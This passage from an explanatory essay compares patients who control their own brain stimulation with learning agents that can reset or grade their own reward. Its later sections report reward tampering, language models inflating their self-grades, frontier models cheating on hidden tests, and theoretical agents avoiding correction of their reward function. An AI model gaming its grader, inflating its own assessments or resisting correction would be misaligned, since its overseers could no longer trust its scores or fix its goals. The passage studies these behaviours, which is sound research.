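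Levodopa and stimulation also differ in timing. Each dose of levodopa makes dopamine rise and then fall, which gives the patient a peak to seek and a trough to escape, while continuous stimulation produces neither. Binder and colleagues tested a related idea by replacing six patients' tablets with a pump that infused apomorphine steadily through the day. The craving and overuse stopped in four of them, even though other patients inject the same drug compulsively. The other two had to give up the pump because of nausea and malaise.

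The result fits the theory that peaks and troughs in the drug supply drive the overuse, but does not confirm it. The pump steadied the supply and also took control of the dose away from the patients, so either change could have helped. The doctors also adjusted the stimulators, and there was no comparison group.

If the timing of stimulation is what matters, continuous DBS may be safe largely because it is continuous. A patient with an on/off switch can undo that protection because each restart acts like a new dose, as Morgan's patient seems to have discovered.

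## What the patients have in common, and what the rarity of runaway use can show

Of the patients described so far, only the pain patient of 1986 clearly lost control of her use of stimulation. Nearly all the evidence comes from single cases and small series, in which doctors recorded different things for different lengths of time. The table compares the main cases and adds a woman with severe depression, whose implant triggered stimulation automatically. *Closed-loop neuromodulation in an individual with treatment-resistant depression* (Scangos, Khambhati and colleagues, 2021) describes her treatment.

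| Patient | Electrode site | Delivery | Who set the amplitude | Observed for | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man with narcolepsy, 1963 | Several, mainly septal | Button | Probably Heath's team | 17 weeks | High total use, trend unknown |
| Man with epilepsy, 1963 | Septal or thalamic (accounts differ) | Button | Probably Heath's team | Not reported | High use, trend unknown |
| B-19, 1972 | Septal | Button | Heath's team | About 9 hours | No satiation before staff stopped him |
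| Pain patient, 1986 | Sensory thalamus | Continuous, plus bursts she triggered | She did | About 3 years | Runaway use |
| Springer's patient, 2006 | Nucleus accumbens region | Continuous | Doctors | 12 months | Smile habituated |
| Eight others who smiled | Nucleus accumbens region | Continuous | Doctors | 15 months to 2 years | Smiles and laughter disappeared |
| Morgan's patient, 2006 | Apparently subthalamic nucleus | Continuous, but he switched it off and on | Doctors | Not reported | Repeated use, trend unknown |
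| German man, 2012 | Nucleus accumbens | Continuous | Doctors | 2 days | Asked once for more, later course unknown |
| Denys's patient | Probably nucleus accumbens | Continuous | Doctors | Not reported | Asked to keep her settings, device switched off |
| Seven Amsterdam patients, 2015 | Nucleus accumbens | Continuous | Doctors | Interviews 6 to 91 months after surgery | Probably short-term fading |
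| Megan, 2019 | Not reported | Continuous | Doctors | About 6 years | Benefit weakens, voltage rises |
| Two London men, 2020 | Subthalamic nucleus | Continuous | Doctors | 12 and 18 months | Movement benefit habituated, settings rose |
| Woman with depression, 2021 | Right ventral capsule/ventral striatum | Bursts triggered by the device | Researchers | Several months | Benefit lasted |

### What separates the repeated users from the rest

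Every patient who repeatedly stimulated themselves had a button, dial or switch. This is true almost by definition, because patients need a control to stimulate themselves. It doesn't show that patients without a control would have left one alone.

The two groups differ less clearly in electrode site, because Heath's septal electrodes probably reached part of the nucleus accumbens, where many of the OCD patients had theirs.

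The pain patient is the only person in the table who could set the amplitude herself. She also had the device at home for years and had a history of dependence on alcohol and opioids. Any of these could explain her runaway use, and one case can't show which did. The man with narcolepsy had a portable button and no reported neglect, but he couldn't set the amplitude and isn't known to have been observed for longer than 17 weeks.

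### What patients can change on their own devices

OCD patients with older implants could only switch the stimulation on or off. The manual *Your Reclaim DBS Therapy for OCD*, from Medtronic, one of the main manufacturers, describes a magnet that the patient holds over the battery unit for a second or two to do this. Some patients get a remote control instead, but only the doctor can change the amplitude.

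Medtronic asks these patients to call their doctor if they notice "inappropriate euphoria", which it defines as "feeling very good even when it isn't justified". A patient who calls will probably get a lower setting. The company's criteria for the implant also include having no substance abuse issues, so the pain patient would probably not have qualified. These sensible precautions also mean that the people most likely to overuse stimulation are rarely able to do so.

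Newer devices can give patients more control. According to Medtronic's *Percept™ PC Deep Brain Stimulation (DBS) patient handbook*, from January 2025, patients can use an app to switch the therapy on and off, choose between groups of settings prepared by the clinician, and raise or lower the stimulation if the clinician allows it. The company also offers this device for OCD, so whether an OCD patient can turn up the current now depends more on the clinician than on the hardware.

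According to Medtronic's programming manual for clinicians (2020), patient adjustment is off by default. A clinician who enables it chooses one setting (amplitude, pulse duration or frequency) and sets its upper and lower limits. The software warns the clinician if the upper limit would deliver more than 30 microcoulombs per square centimetre in each phase of a pulse, because higher levels may damage tissue. The clinician can override the warning by ticking a box.

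The same manual describes an option that increases the current gradually whenever stimulation starts. If Morgan's patient was seeking a surge at the moment of switching on, a gradual start might have removed the reward while still letting him turn the stimulator on and off himself.

Medtronic also sells adaptive stimulation, in which the device adjusts the amplitude in response to brain activity, between a minimum and a maximum that the clinician sets. For now, it is available only for Parkinson's disease.

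### The depression implant with a daily limit

Scangos and colleagues' patient was 36 and had been severely depressed since childhood. The team first placed ten temporary electrodes in her brain for ten days. Stimulating the right ventral capsule/ventral striatum improved her symptoms. Fast electrical activity in her amygdala, a region involved in emotion, was stronger when her symptoms were worse. The team then implanted a device that delivered six seconds of stimulation at 1 milliampere when it detected this pattern of activity.

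Her score on a standard depression scale was 33 before treatment and 14 after 12 days. Several months later it was below 10, which counts as remission. There was no comparison group, so expectation may have contributed to her improvement.

The device detected the pattern 468 times a day on average. Because evening stimulation disturbed her sleep, the team limited the device to 300 bursts a day, or 30 minutes in total. It reached that limit on 81 per cent of days, usually at about 7.40 in the evening.

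Her case shows that mood can stay improved on half an hour of stimulation a day. The number of bursts doesn't show how much stimulation she would have chosen for herself, because she had no button and couldn't feel the bursts at the setting the team chose. When the team doubled the current or changed contacts, she did notice the stimulation, and in some trials it helped her less.

### How many patients have had the chance?

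A patient who doesn't develop runaway use is evidence that it is rare only if the patient could have developed it and somebody would have noticed. The stimulation has to lift the patient's mood, the patient has to be able to adjust the stimulation, and doctors have to follow the patient for long enough.

Beydler, Katzell and colleagues (2023), in *Deep brain stimulation programming for intractable obsessive–compulsive disorder*, say that two-thirds of electrode contacts have no noticeable effect on mood. They tested all eight of one woman's contacts, raising the current in small steps, and never saw a smile or any euphoria. Higher currents made her sweaty and nauseous. Five months after they settled on a setting, she reported a good mood and a 25 per cent reduction in her OCD symptoms. She benefited from DBS but never had an immediate high to pursue, so her restraint isn't evidence of how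 people who do have one would behave.

Many of the others are excluded because they can't change the stimulation themselves. Some Parkinson's patients can adjust their amplitude, but for many of them this may do little for their mood. The OCD patients who felt euphoric depended on their doctors for every increase.

In the table, only the pain patient clearly meets all three conditions. She lost control, but her case was published for that reason, so it cannot show how often such patients do. To estimate that rate, researchers would need a group of patients who meet the conditions, chosen without knowing how they had fared.

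Even a group with no cases at all would leave a good deal of uncertainty. Suppose that a proportion p of eligible patients would develop runaway use. If the patients don't influence one another, the chance of finding no cases among n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the true rate were higher than this, more than 95 per cent of groups of that size would contain at least one case. The figures below illustrate the arithmetic and are not estimates from any study.

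| Eligible patients, none with runaway use | Highest rate still compatible with the result |
|---|---|
| 7 | 35% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

The upper bound on the rate of runaway use can depend heavily on which patients we count. Suppose 1,000 patients have implants and none shows runaway use. Stimulation lifts the mood of only 300 of them, 30 of those can raise the amplitude, and doctors follow only 10 of the 30 for long enough. Counting all 1,000 patients gives an upper bound of about 0.3 per cent, while counting only those 10 gives 26 per cent.

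Missed cases raise the upper bound further. If doctors caught only a quarter of cases, as in the study of impulse control disorders that Eisinger and colleagues cited, finding no cases among 100 eligible patients would leave an upper bound of about 12 per cent instead of 3.

Trials of automatic psychiatric implants are still much too small to show whether patients escalate or habituate. *Intracranial closed-loop neuromodulation as an intervention for neuropsychiatric disorders* found five such studies from 2021 to 2024, each with one to five participants. In these trials, too, the device triggers the stimulation, so larger ones would not answer the question either.

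### Four explanations for the rarity

Runaway use may be rare because patients have little access to the controls, because the effect wears off, or because a moderate amount of stimulation satisfies them. It may also only seem rare because doctors don't hear about it. Each explanation predicts something different for patients who can set their own amplitude.

| Explanation | Prediction | Case that fits best |
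|---|---|---|
| Restricted access | Use rises towards the limit, and the original setting still works | Pain patient, 1986 |
| Habituation | The original setting stops working, and patients either raise the amplitude or lose interest | Springer's patient |
| Satisfaction at a moderate level | Use settles below the limit, and the effect continues | German man, in part |
| Under-reporting | Careful questions and device records reveal cases that doctors had missed | Morgan's patient |

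Restricted access is the best-supported explanation for the rarity of runaway use. The OCD patients could not raise their own voltage, which is enough to explain why none of them showed it. This does not mean they would have gone to the maximum if they could. When de Haan and colleagues interviewed their 18 patients, a few worried about depending on the hospital for changes of settings and new batteries. One said this dependence kept him from emigrating to be near his son. Most did not feel dependent, which would be surprising if they badly wanted more stimulation.

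Habituation protects patients only if the effect disappears at every setting they can reach, as the smile seems to have done. Otherwise it leads to higher settings, as it did for Megan and the two London men. The cases of habituation therefore explain less about why runaway use is rare than they first seem to.

Habituation may also depend on continuous stimulation. Scangos and colleagues note that the immediate response does not always last when stimulation is continuous, and suggest that short bursts can produce it repeatedly. The *Proceedings of the 11th Annual Deep Brain Stimulation Think Tank* reports that the wider trial had enrolled four patients and that the immediate antidepressant effect could be reliably repeated. If this holds in more people, habituation could protect patients with a button less than it protects patients on continuous stimulation, because those with a button would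 also be stimulating themselves in bursts.

The evidence that patients are satisfied with a moderate level of stimulation is weak. The German man disliked 5 volts, and Beydler's patient felt sick at higher currents, but both were reacting to unpleasant effects. Someone who stops because of nausea may go further once the nausea is gone. Beydler and colleagues later found that a lower frequency let their patient tolerate longer pulses without feeling sick.

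Amplitudes in depression trials are slightly more encouraging. *Dosing of Electrical Parameters in Deep Brain Stimulation (DBS) for Intractable Depression* lists a group of 17 patients followed for three years. Their amplitude started at 3.5 volts and was 4.3 volts at the optimal setting, a small rise compared with Megan's. But the doctors chose the settings and found little need to go higher. The patients might not have stopped there if they had been in control.

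Averages can also hide individual escalation. To take an invented example, if 15 of those 17 patients had stayed at 3.5 volts and two had gone up to 10.3, the average would still have been 4.3. Khosravi found that many depression studies did not report full data for each patient. His review also excluded conference abstracts, which is how the London doctors reported their two men.

Under-reporting is more likely to hide mild cases than severe ones. A patient who stops washing and begs relatives to take the controller away will probably come to a doctor's attention, and journal editors like to publish unusual cases. Heavy use is also noticeable because it drains the battery, which typically lasted only 6 to 16 months in the older OCD implants. It is less obvious with rechargeable batteries. For Beydler's patient, the device software predicted that a strong setting would lengthen daily charging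 from 20 minutes to only 30.

### A study that could separate them

A better study would recruit people whose mood reliably rises with the current and let half of them set their own amplitude, up to a limit their clinicians considered safe. The other half would have no control. Each of them would receive the same pattern of changes as a partner in the first group, scaled to their own safe range. Like Rossi and Stutz's playback test in rats, this would separate the effects of pursuing the stimulation from those of the current itself.

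The controller would have to record attempts to go above the limit as well as actual changes. Otherwise, a patient who kept trying to exceed it would look the same as one who was content just below it. Some of the technology already exists. The programmer that Medtronic describes for epilepsy patients counts how often they press a button to record a seizure, and the newer Percept app saves the current settings whenever a patient records an event.

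To test for habituation, researchers would have patients rate their mood every day and, once a month, would return them to their original amplitude without telling them when. A weaker effect than in the first weeks would suggest habituation. If the effect recovered after a few days at another setting, short-term fading would be the better explanation.

To test for satisfaction instead, the researchers could get the patients' consent in advance and then, at some point, halve the current that each step on the controller delivers. Patients who wanted a particular mood would turn the controller up until they felt the same as before, then stop. Those who adjusted it out of habit would leave it where it was or make their usual movements. Those who wanted as much stimulation as possible would already be at the limit and would keep trying to pass it.

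Relatives would report on meals, sleep, washing and time with other people, because the device can't record which of these the stimulation has displaced. Each patient could also name someone with the authority to lock the controller and keep it locked even if the patient later objected, as the pain patient did.

The study would have to last well over a year, because the smile took about three months to disappear and the pain patient's use developed over years. Ten patients might be enough to show whether the effect commonly fades, because the researchers would compare each patient with their own first weeks. Measuring the risk of runaway use would take many more patients. Even if none of 100 patients developed it, the true rate could still be 3 per cent, roughly the rate at which Parkinson's patients are thought to develop compulsive overuse of their dopamine drugs.

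## Learning programs that can reset or grade their own reward

Nobody has yet run a trial in which only half the patients can set their own stimulation, but the equivalent is easy to run on software. A researcher can train one learning program with a button that acts on the program's reward, train an otherwise identical program without the button, and repeat the comparison dozens of times. Researchers have recently done this with programs that solve small grid puzzles and with language models.

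### Policies, rewards and returns

These programs are trained by reinforcement learning. At each step, the program (called an agent) receives some information about its surroundings, takes an action and gets a number called the reward. Its policy is the rule that gives each action a probability in each situation. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, which is one attempt at the task, and later rewards usually count for less. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is called the discount, so at γ = 0.99 a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent of its value. During training, an algorithm makes an action more probable if it led to a higher return than expected and less probable if it led to a lower one.

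Arguments that an agent will tamper with its reward whenever it can are usually about the optimal policy, the one with the highest average return. Training does not always find that policy, so a trained agent may leave its reward alone when the optimal policy would tamper with it, or tamper when the optimal policy would not.

### A reward for relieving needs

In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) trained agents on two puzzles. In DoorKey, the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and walk to a goal within 640 steps, and it sees only a seven-by-seven patch of squares. It gets a reward between 0.1 and 1 for reaching the goal, and the reward is larger for a faster solution. In KeyCorridor, the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball within 270 steps.

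Such puzzles are hard to learn because an agent that starts out moving at random seldom reaches the goal. Designers therefore often add smaller rewards along the way. Metoyer modelled these loosely on drives such as hunger. The agent has three needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need is a number between 0 and 1 that starts every episode at 0.5 and grows by a fixed amount per step. A new view lowers the first need by 0.1, while picking up an object or opening a door takes the matching need down to zero. The drive D is the sum of the squared needs, and the reward at step t is the amount by which the drive falls:

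D = h₁² + h₂² + h₃²

rₜ = Dₜ − Dₜ₊₁

At the start, the drive D is 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. If the agent could pick up the key at once, the second need would drop to zero and the agent would earn 0.25, ignoring the growth in needs during that step. On steps when the needs only grow, the drive rises and the reward is negative.

Some agents also had a reset action, which set all three needs to zero. Using it at the start of an episode gave an immediate reward of 0.75 but did not help solve the puzzle. This is reward tampering, the machine-learning form of wireheading, in which an agent alters its reward function or the function's input. The reset altered only the input, which was the three needs.

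### Why relief can pay no more than 0.75

An agent cannot get rich by pressing repeatedly, because the needs have to grow again before another press pays, and their growth costs as much as the next press earns. For an episode of three steps, the rewards add up like this:

(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + (D₂ − D₃) = D₀ − D₃

In an episode of any length, every drive between the first and the last appears once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign, so it cancels. The final drive cannot be negative, so the total is at most D₀, which is 0.75.

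With discounting, the total still cannot exceed 0.75. D₂, for example, enters the second reward with a minus sign and weight γ, and the third with a plus sign and weight γ². These terms add up to −γ(1 − γ)D₂, which is never positive. The same reasoning applies to every other drive after the first. The reset doesn't affect the proof, because it only sets D to zero, a value D could have had anyway.

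Suppose the needs grow by 1/160 per step, so that after a press they take 80 steps to return to 0.5. A second press would then give the agent another reward of 0.75, but, ignoring discounting, the agent would already have lost exactly 0.75 in small amounts as the needs grew.

An episode that never reaches the goal therefore returns at most 0.75. Metoyer compared this with episodes that do reach it, on 200 layouts of each puzzle. When the needs grew at the rates used for agents with the reset, the shortest solution returned at least 1.19 on every layout without pressing it. Pressing it once or twice on the way to the goal raised that minimum to 1.46. Solving the puzzle was therefore still optimal, and the reset was barely worth using. On a simplified grid where Metoyer could calculate the best policy exactly, pressing the reset added only 0.012 or 0.048 to the return, depending on how fast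 the needs grew, because using the key and the door would have relieved them anyway.

### The agents with the reset failed

Metoyer trained each agent for two million steps with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm, and counted a run as solving the puzzle if the agent succeeded in at least 90 per cent of its attempts over the last tenth of training. In DoorKey, 2 of 80 runs with the reset solved the puzzle, compared with 71 of 80 without it. In KeyCorridor, none of the 20 runs with the reset solved it, compared with all 20 without the reset.

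The DoorKey runs used one of two growth rates and differed in whether the algorithm used normalisation, which rescales the learning signal within each small batch of experience. The last two columns give the median share of steps that agents spent on the reset action near the end of training. In the runs without a reset, the action was still available but had no effect.

| Growth per step | Normalisation | Solved with reset | Solved without | Pressing with reset | Pressing without |
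|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/160 | On | 1 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 6.1% | 0.0% |
| 1/160 | Off | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 9.6% | 8.1% |
| 1/40 | On | 1 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 27.0% | 0.0% |
| 1/40 | Off | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 18.9% | 1.9% |

The relief reward helped agents solve the DoorKey puzzle, but adding the reset made it harmful. With normalisation on, 11 of 20 agents solved the puzzle without any reward for relief. Adding the relief reward at the slower growth rate raised that to 20, and adding the reset as well cut it to 1. Metoyer could not make the same comparison with normalisation off, because no agent learned the puzzle from the task reward alone in that condition.

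### They were not pressing compulsively

These agents did not press the button at a high rate, as Olds's rats did. At the slower growth rate, the trained agents pressed it on fewer than 14.3 per cent of steps, the rate expected from choosing among their seven actions at random. Their other actions were close to random too. Metoyer measured this with entropy, which is zero if the agent always takes the same action in a given situation and has a maximum of 1.946, when all seven actions are equally likely. The median was between 1.84 and 1.94 in the four settings with the reset. These agents usually picked up the key, but opened the door in only 14 to 17 per cent of episodes and wandered until time was nearly up.

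The programs pressed more often when their needs grew faster. With normalisation on, they waited about 16 steps between presses at the slower growth rate and about 4 at the faster one. Each need grows by roughly 0.1 in either interval. Because the formula squares the needs, three needs of 0.1 make a drive of only 0.03, so pressing earlier would have brought almost no reward.

Pressing had been much heavier earlier in training. With normalisation on and the slower growth rate, the median agent pressed on 25 per cent of steps after 200,000 steps, a tenth of the total, and on 6 per cent by the end. At the faster growth rate, the figure fell from 71 to 27 per cent. Anyone who had looked only at the earlier point would have had good reason to call the faster-growth group compulsive.

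In most runs, the agents had learned little that the early pressing could displace. All but one of the 80 agents reached the goal at least once, typically by chance within the first 30,000 steps. Of the 77 that reached it but ended up failing, only seven had ever succeeded in a tenth of their recent attempts and then fallen to half their best rate or less. In those seven, pressing rose before success declined, as it would if pressing had displaced the skill. The other 70 showed no such rise and fall, so "failure to learn" describes the result better than "addiction to the button".

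Even so, when Metoyer replayed the trained DoorKey agents, they earned 93 to 96 per cent of the maximum possible from relief. Their average drive was between 0.018 and 0.043, down from 0.75 at the start. But their total return was about 0.7, less than half of what a good solution would have earned.

Metoyer suggests a reason but did not test it. A random agent presses about 91 times in 640 steps, which may be enough to keep its needs low and get most of the relief. Training would then have little to improve except the timing of the presses, and the frequent rewards from pressing would outweigh the rare reward for reaching the goal.

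The reset may also have taken away the agents' guidance. When the need to pick things up is at 0.1, taking the key earns a relief reward of 0.01 instead of 0.25, which hardly guides the agent towards the key. But this can't be the whole explanation, because all 20 agents learned KeyCorridor from the task reward alone. Metoyer could run a version of Rossi and Stutz's playback test by recording when one agent pressed and then resetting another agent's needs on the same schedule, whatever that agent did. If the second agent also failed, the cause would be the low needs and not the pressing.

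### A price on each press

Metoyer also subtracted a fixed amount from the task reward each time an agent pressed the reset. These runs used DoorKey at the slower growth rate with normalisation on.

| Price per press | Solved | Median share of steps spent pressing | Median episode length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% | 635 steps |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% | 627 steps |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% | 35 steps |
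| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0.0% | 22 steps |

At a penalty of 0.01 per press, agents still pressed about 27 times per episode. This reduced their reward by 0.27, more than a third of the most they could gain from relief. At 0.1, the same number of presses would have reduced it by 2.7, more than relief could make up. On the simplified grid, the best policy stops pressing once the penalty passes about 0.011, so the agents' behaviour changed roughly where it should have, though Metoyer tested no penalty between 0.01 and 0.1.

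Metoyer had expected the agents to keep pressing the reset at a penalty of 0.1 and only 3 of 20 to solve the puzzle, but all 20 solved it. Seven of them still pressed at least once per episode, so an agent could use the reset a little and still succeed. The penalty undid only some of the harm. Averaged over all of training, agents succeeded in 60 per cent of attempts at a penalty of 0.1 and 82 per cent at a penalty of 1, compared with 90 per cent when they had no reset.

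### A bonus with no cap

Another group of 20 agents had no reset. They received a fixed bonus each time they picked something up, changed a door or saw something new, and the bonus was just as large for repeats. All 20 spent their episodes repeatedly picking up and dropping the key. They averaged about 297 pick-ups per episode, which, with the drops in between, took up roughly 593 of the 640 steps.

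These agents had learned a better policy than solving the puzzle, at least by the reward they were trained on. They collected about 77 in bonuses per episode, while the goal was worth at most 1. People usually have this behavior in mind when they warn that an agent will pursue its reward without limit. Here it came from an ordinary puzzle action that was rewarded every time, without any access to the reward system. Metoyer did not test a reset with an uncapped reward, which would have been the closest software equivalent of Niven's wirehead.

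The cap reduced this kind of repetition but did not eliminate it. With normalisation off, as it was for the agents with the uncapped bonus, none of 100 DoorKey runs with the capped relief reward and no reset fell into the habit. With normalisation on, 9 of 20 did at a growth rate of 1/40, and these are all nine of the failures without the reset in the table of DoorKey results. At 1/30, 18 of 20 did. The habit left these agents worse off, because handling the key relieved one need while the other two stayed high. At a still faster growth rate, agents with the habit had average returns of about −0.94. In KeyCorridor, no agent kept up the habit.

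These results come from a single-author preprint that tested one learning algorithm on two small grid puzzles. Nearly all the algorithm's settings were the same throughout, including one that encourages varied behaviour. A different value for that setting might have helped agents that were acting almost at random. A software fault also made the program miss door openings in the first episode of each training environment. This doesn't affect the proof of the cap, but its effect on learning is unknown. Metoyer compared solving against the cap only after the experiments had ended, and the calculation assumes the agents could see the whole grid, which they could not.

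But the gap between 2 of 80 and 71 of 80 is far too large to be chance. Metoyer wrote down predictions before each main round of experiments and reports all of them, including the 9 of 23 hypotheses that failed, though readers have only Metoyer's word for when the predictions were fixed.

### When full marks are always available

In Metoyer's puzzles, a second press straight after the first pays almost nothing. A program that grades its own work can collect full marks every time, and for that case Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, prove that the optimal policy always manipulates the reward. The proof has three assumptions:

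- One action, the manipulation, always yields the highest possible reward, which is 1.
- Honest work yields at most r on average, and r is less than 1.
- The manipulation is available in every situation.

An agent that manipulates at every step earns 1 each time. With the discount, this adds up to 1 + γ + γ² + …, or 1/(1 − γ), and no policy can do better. Now suppose the agent does one step of honest work and then behaves as well as possible for ever after. It earns at most r for the first step and γ/(1 − γ) for the rest. The difference is at least

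1/(1 − γ) − [r + γ/(1 − γ)] = 1 − r > 0

With γ = 0.9 and r = 0.8, for example, constant manipulation is worth 10, and one step of honest work lowers that to 9.8 at best. The agent never recovers the 0.2, so manipulation is the better choice at every step, however patient the agent is.

The proof is sound, but its conclusion depends mainly on its first assumption. Metoyer's reset violates that assumption because the needs have to grow back before another press is rewarded. In that case, the optimal policy pressed once or twice and then worked on the puzzle. The proof also describes only the optimal policy, so experiments are needed to determine whether a language model learns to manipulate its grades.

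### Two language models as their own examiners

Africa and Ting trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral AI's Mistral-7B. The models had to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative, do single-digit arithmetic, and summarise news articles in one sentence. In two of the three conditions, the model answered and then graded its own answer between 0 and 1.

| Condition | Did the model grade itself? | What set the reward |
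|---|---|---|
| Control | No | An outside score |
| Honest | Yes | An outside score, with the model's grade ignored |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade |

The Honest condition serves as the control. Models may overrate their work for reasons unrelated to reward, but the prompts in Honest and Selfgrade were the same, so any extra grade inflation in Selfgrade must come from the link between grade and reward. Training lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples per task.

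The clearest result came from Llama's summaries, where reward in Selfgrade rose to about 0.95 while the outside score stayed near 0.05. Both were about 0.20 in Control. Africa and Ting measured inflation as the average grade minus the average outside score. For summaries, it reached about 0.92 in Selfgrade and about 0.55 in Honest, so around three-fifths of the inflation was present even when the grade brought no reward. Both inflation figures may be too high, because the outside score counts the words a summary shares with a reference version, so a good summary in different words scores badly.

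For film reviews, inflation in Selfgrade was only about 0.20. In Honest it was close to zero or negative for both reviews and arithmetic. Africa and Ting conclude that manipulation is worst on ambiguous tasks. They suggest that guaranteed full marks are more attractive when an honest answer might not earn a good score. But their measure has a ceiling that could produce much of the difference between tasks. A model that always gives itself full marks and gets 80 per cent of its answers right can show inflation of at most 0.20. The smaller figure for reviews may therefore reflect better answers rather than more honest grades.

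Mistral also inflated its grades in arithmetic, but it got 75 per cent of the sums right. Africa and Ting take this as a sign that capable models may treat manipulation and honest work as two sources of reward that add up. That explanation fits the set-up poorly, because a correct sum earned nothing in Selfgrade. It is more likely that Mistral could already do single-digit arithmetic and did not lose the ability during training.

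The dominance proof does not imply that answers must get worse. A correct answer and a nonsensical one get the same reward if both receive full marks, so the reward does nothing to maintain the quality of the answers. Llama's summaries may have deteriorated for that reason, because each update changed both how the model wrote its answers and how it graded them, while only the grade affected the reward. At least for Llama's summaries, the grades rose almost to the maximum, as the proof predicts for an optimal policy.

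The experiment covers two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards, and each model could inflate its grade just by writing a higher number. Africa and Ting warn that larger models might not inflate their grades, or might do so more subtly. They also doubt that ignoring a model's grades will always be enough, because a model with situational awareness could inflate them to influence whether people deploy it.

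Frontier models in 2026 exploit their graders in some tests. The evaluation organisation METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up. Some of the model's submissions were built to reveal a task's hidden tests. Cheating rates vary widely between models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which averages over 25 scenarios, records cheating in 8.0 per cent of runs for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that rates in the same tracker range from 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

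## Whether the patients' record says anything about agents that set their own reward

Metoyer's agents with a reset hardly ever learned their puzzle, and the Llama model that Africa and Ting trained gave its poor summaries nearly full marks. Both results seem to support a general claim, that an agent able to set its own reward will do so without limit. The patients seem to count against it, because only one of them clearly lost control. But "without limit" covers four claims:

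- The agent drives the signal to its maximum.
- It never stops.
- It drops its other aims.
- It defends its access to the signal.

Any of these can be true without the others. An agent following the optimal policy in Metoyer's puzzle presses the reset once or twice and still solves the task. A patient whose doctor had capped the amplitude could spend all day at the cap and neglect everything else without reaching the device's maximum.

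| Case | Driven to the maximum? | Never stops? | Other aims dropped? | Access defended? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rossi and Stutz's eight self-depriving rats | Experimenters set the current | Pressed in daily half-hour sessions | Yes, food and water | Not tested |
| B-19 | Heath's team set the current | Did not stop before staff intervened | Not tested | Protested and pleaded |
| Pain patient, 1986 | In short bursts | Took short breaks, ending unknown | Neglected hygiene and family | Demanded the device back, but also asked for limits |
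| German man | Disliked the top setting | Not tested | No sign of it | Accepted a refusal |
| Metoyer's agents with a reset | Nearly all the possible relief, but under half of a good total | Still pressing at the end of training | Most never learned the task | Not tested |
| Llama grading its summaries | Nearly | Grades stayed high in training | Summaries got worse | Not tested |

No finite experiment can prove that an agent never stops. Valenstein and Beer's rat, which spent 20 days at the lever, comes closest. Neither software experiment tests whether an agent defends its access to the button, because nobody tried to take the button away.

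### An agent that chooses by predicted reward

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) make the most thorough case for the general claim, without relying on evidence from rats or patients. They imagine an agent with a "delusion box", a device between the world and the agent's senses that the agent can program to change whatever it is about to observe. The reward, a number from 0 to 1, is part of what it observes. At each step, the agent predicts the total reward that would follow each possible action and takes the action with the highest total. It is modelled on AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs every computable environment consistent with its experience and that no real computer could run.

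Once this agent is confident enough that the box exists, it programs the box to output 1 at every step. Let P be the probability it gives to the box existing, and r the average reward it expects per step if the box exists but it doesn't use it. Using the box is worth more than P per step. Not using it is worth less than P·r + (1 − P), because even in a world without a box the agent can earn at most 1. The agent will therefore use the box, at the latest, when

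P > P·r + (1 − P), which is the same as P > 1/(2 − r)

The agent needs to be 67 per cent sure if honest work earns 0.5 per step, and 91 per cent sure if it earns 0.9. An agent that earns more without the box therefore needs to be surer before using it, but if it is sure enough it will still use the box, unless honest work already earns the maximum.

The first two claims follow because any step without the box can only lower the expected total. The third is true in an odd way, since this agent never had an aim besides reward and so has nothing to drop. Using the box doesn't keep it from acting in the world, because each of its actions has one part that programs the box and another that acts in the world. It neglects the designer's task because the task no longer affects its reward.

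For the fourth claim, Ring and Orseau let the world rewrite the agent's code. In a simplified case, the agent either keeps its code or turns into a "simpleton" that gets no reward. The best policy for getting reward is then the same as the best policy for an agent whose only task is to survive. Ring and Orseau compare using the box to human drug use, but point out that their agent can still reason and receive information about the world. The pain patient's verbal abilities, by contrast, got worse while the current was on.

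Even within this framework, the claim does not cover every agent. Ring and Orseau also consider a knowledge-seeking agent, which does not keep using the box because it learns nothing from observations it has written itself.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) are more cautious in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. By their definition, an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can do so and the event increases its observed reward. They conclude that a standard reinforcement learning agent "may" have an instrumental goal to tamper with its reward function. It has no such goal, for example, if every state already earns the maximum reward.

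Their main example is a small grid where the agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the reward function at first rewards rocks, and a visit to the user would correct it. The agent can also change the function itself by stepping on certain squares. The optimal standard agent changes it to reward both rocks and diamonds, then gathers both. It keeps working after tampering because its reward still depends on what it brings to the goal area. It also has a reason to avoid the user, who would change the function to penalize rocks.

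Everitt and colleagues also describe agents that judge possible futures by their current reward function. Such an agent has no reason to wirehead, because changing the function would not make any future look better to it, but it may still resist having the function changed. If it foresees that a new function would change its later behaviour, it avoids the user and keeps gathering rocks. If it plans as though its later behaviour would not change, it accepts the correction and ends up gathering diamonds.

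Everitt and colleagues cite Olds's rats and the 1986 patient as real examples of this kind of tampering. They describe her as one of several people treated for mental illness, but her electrode was for pain. Neither their formal argument nor Ring and Orseau's uses these examples, so a patient who puts the dial down cannot refute either argument. Such a patient shows only that people don't always choose by predicted reward, or that the electrode's current is not the reward they predict.

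### Can reward train an agent without becoming its goal?

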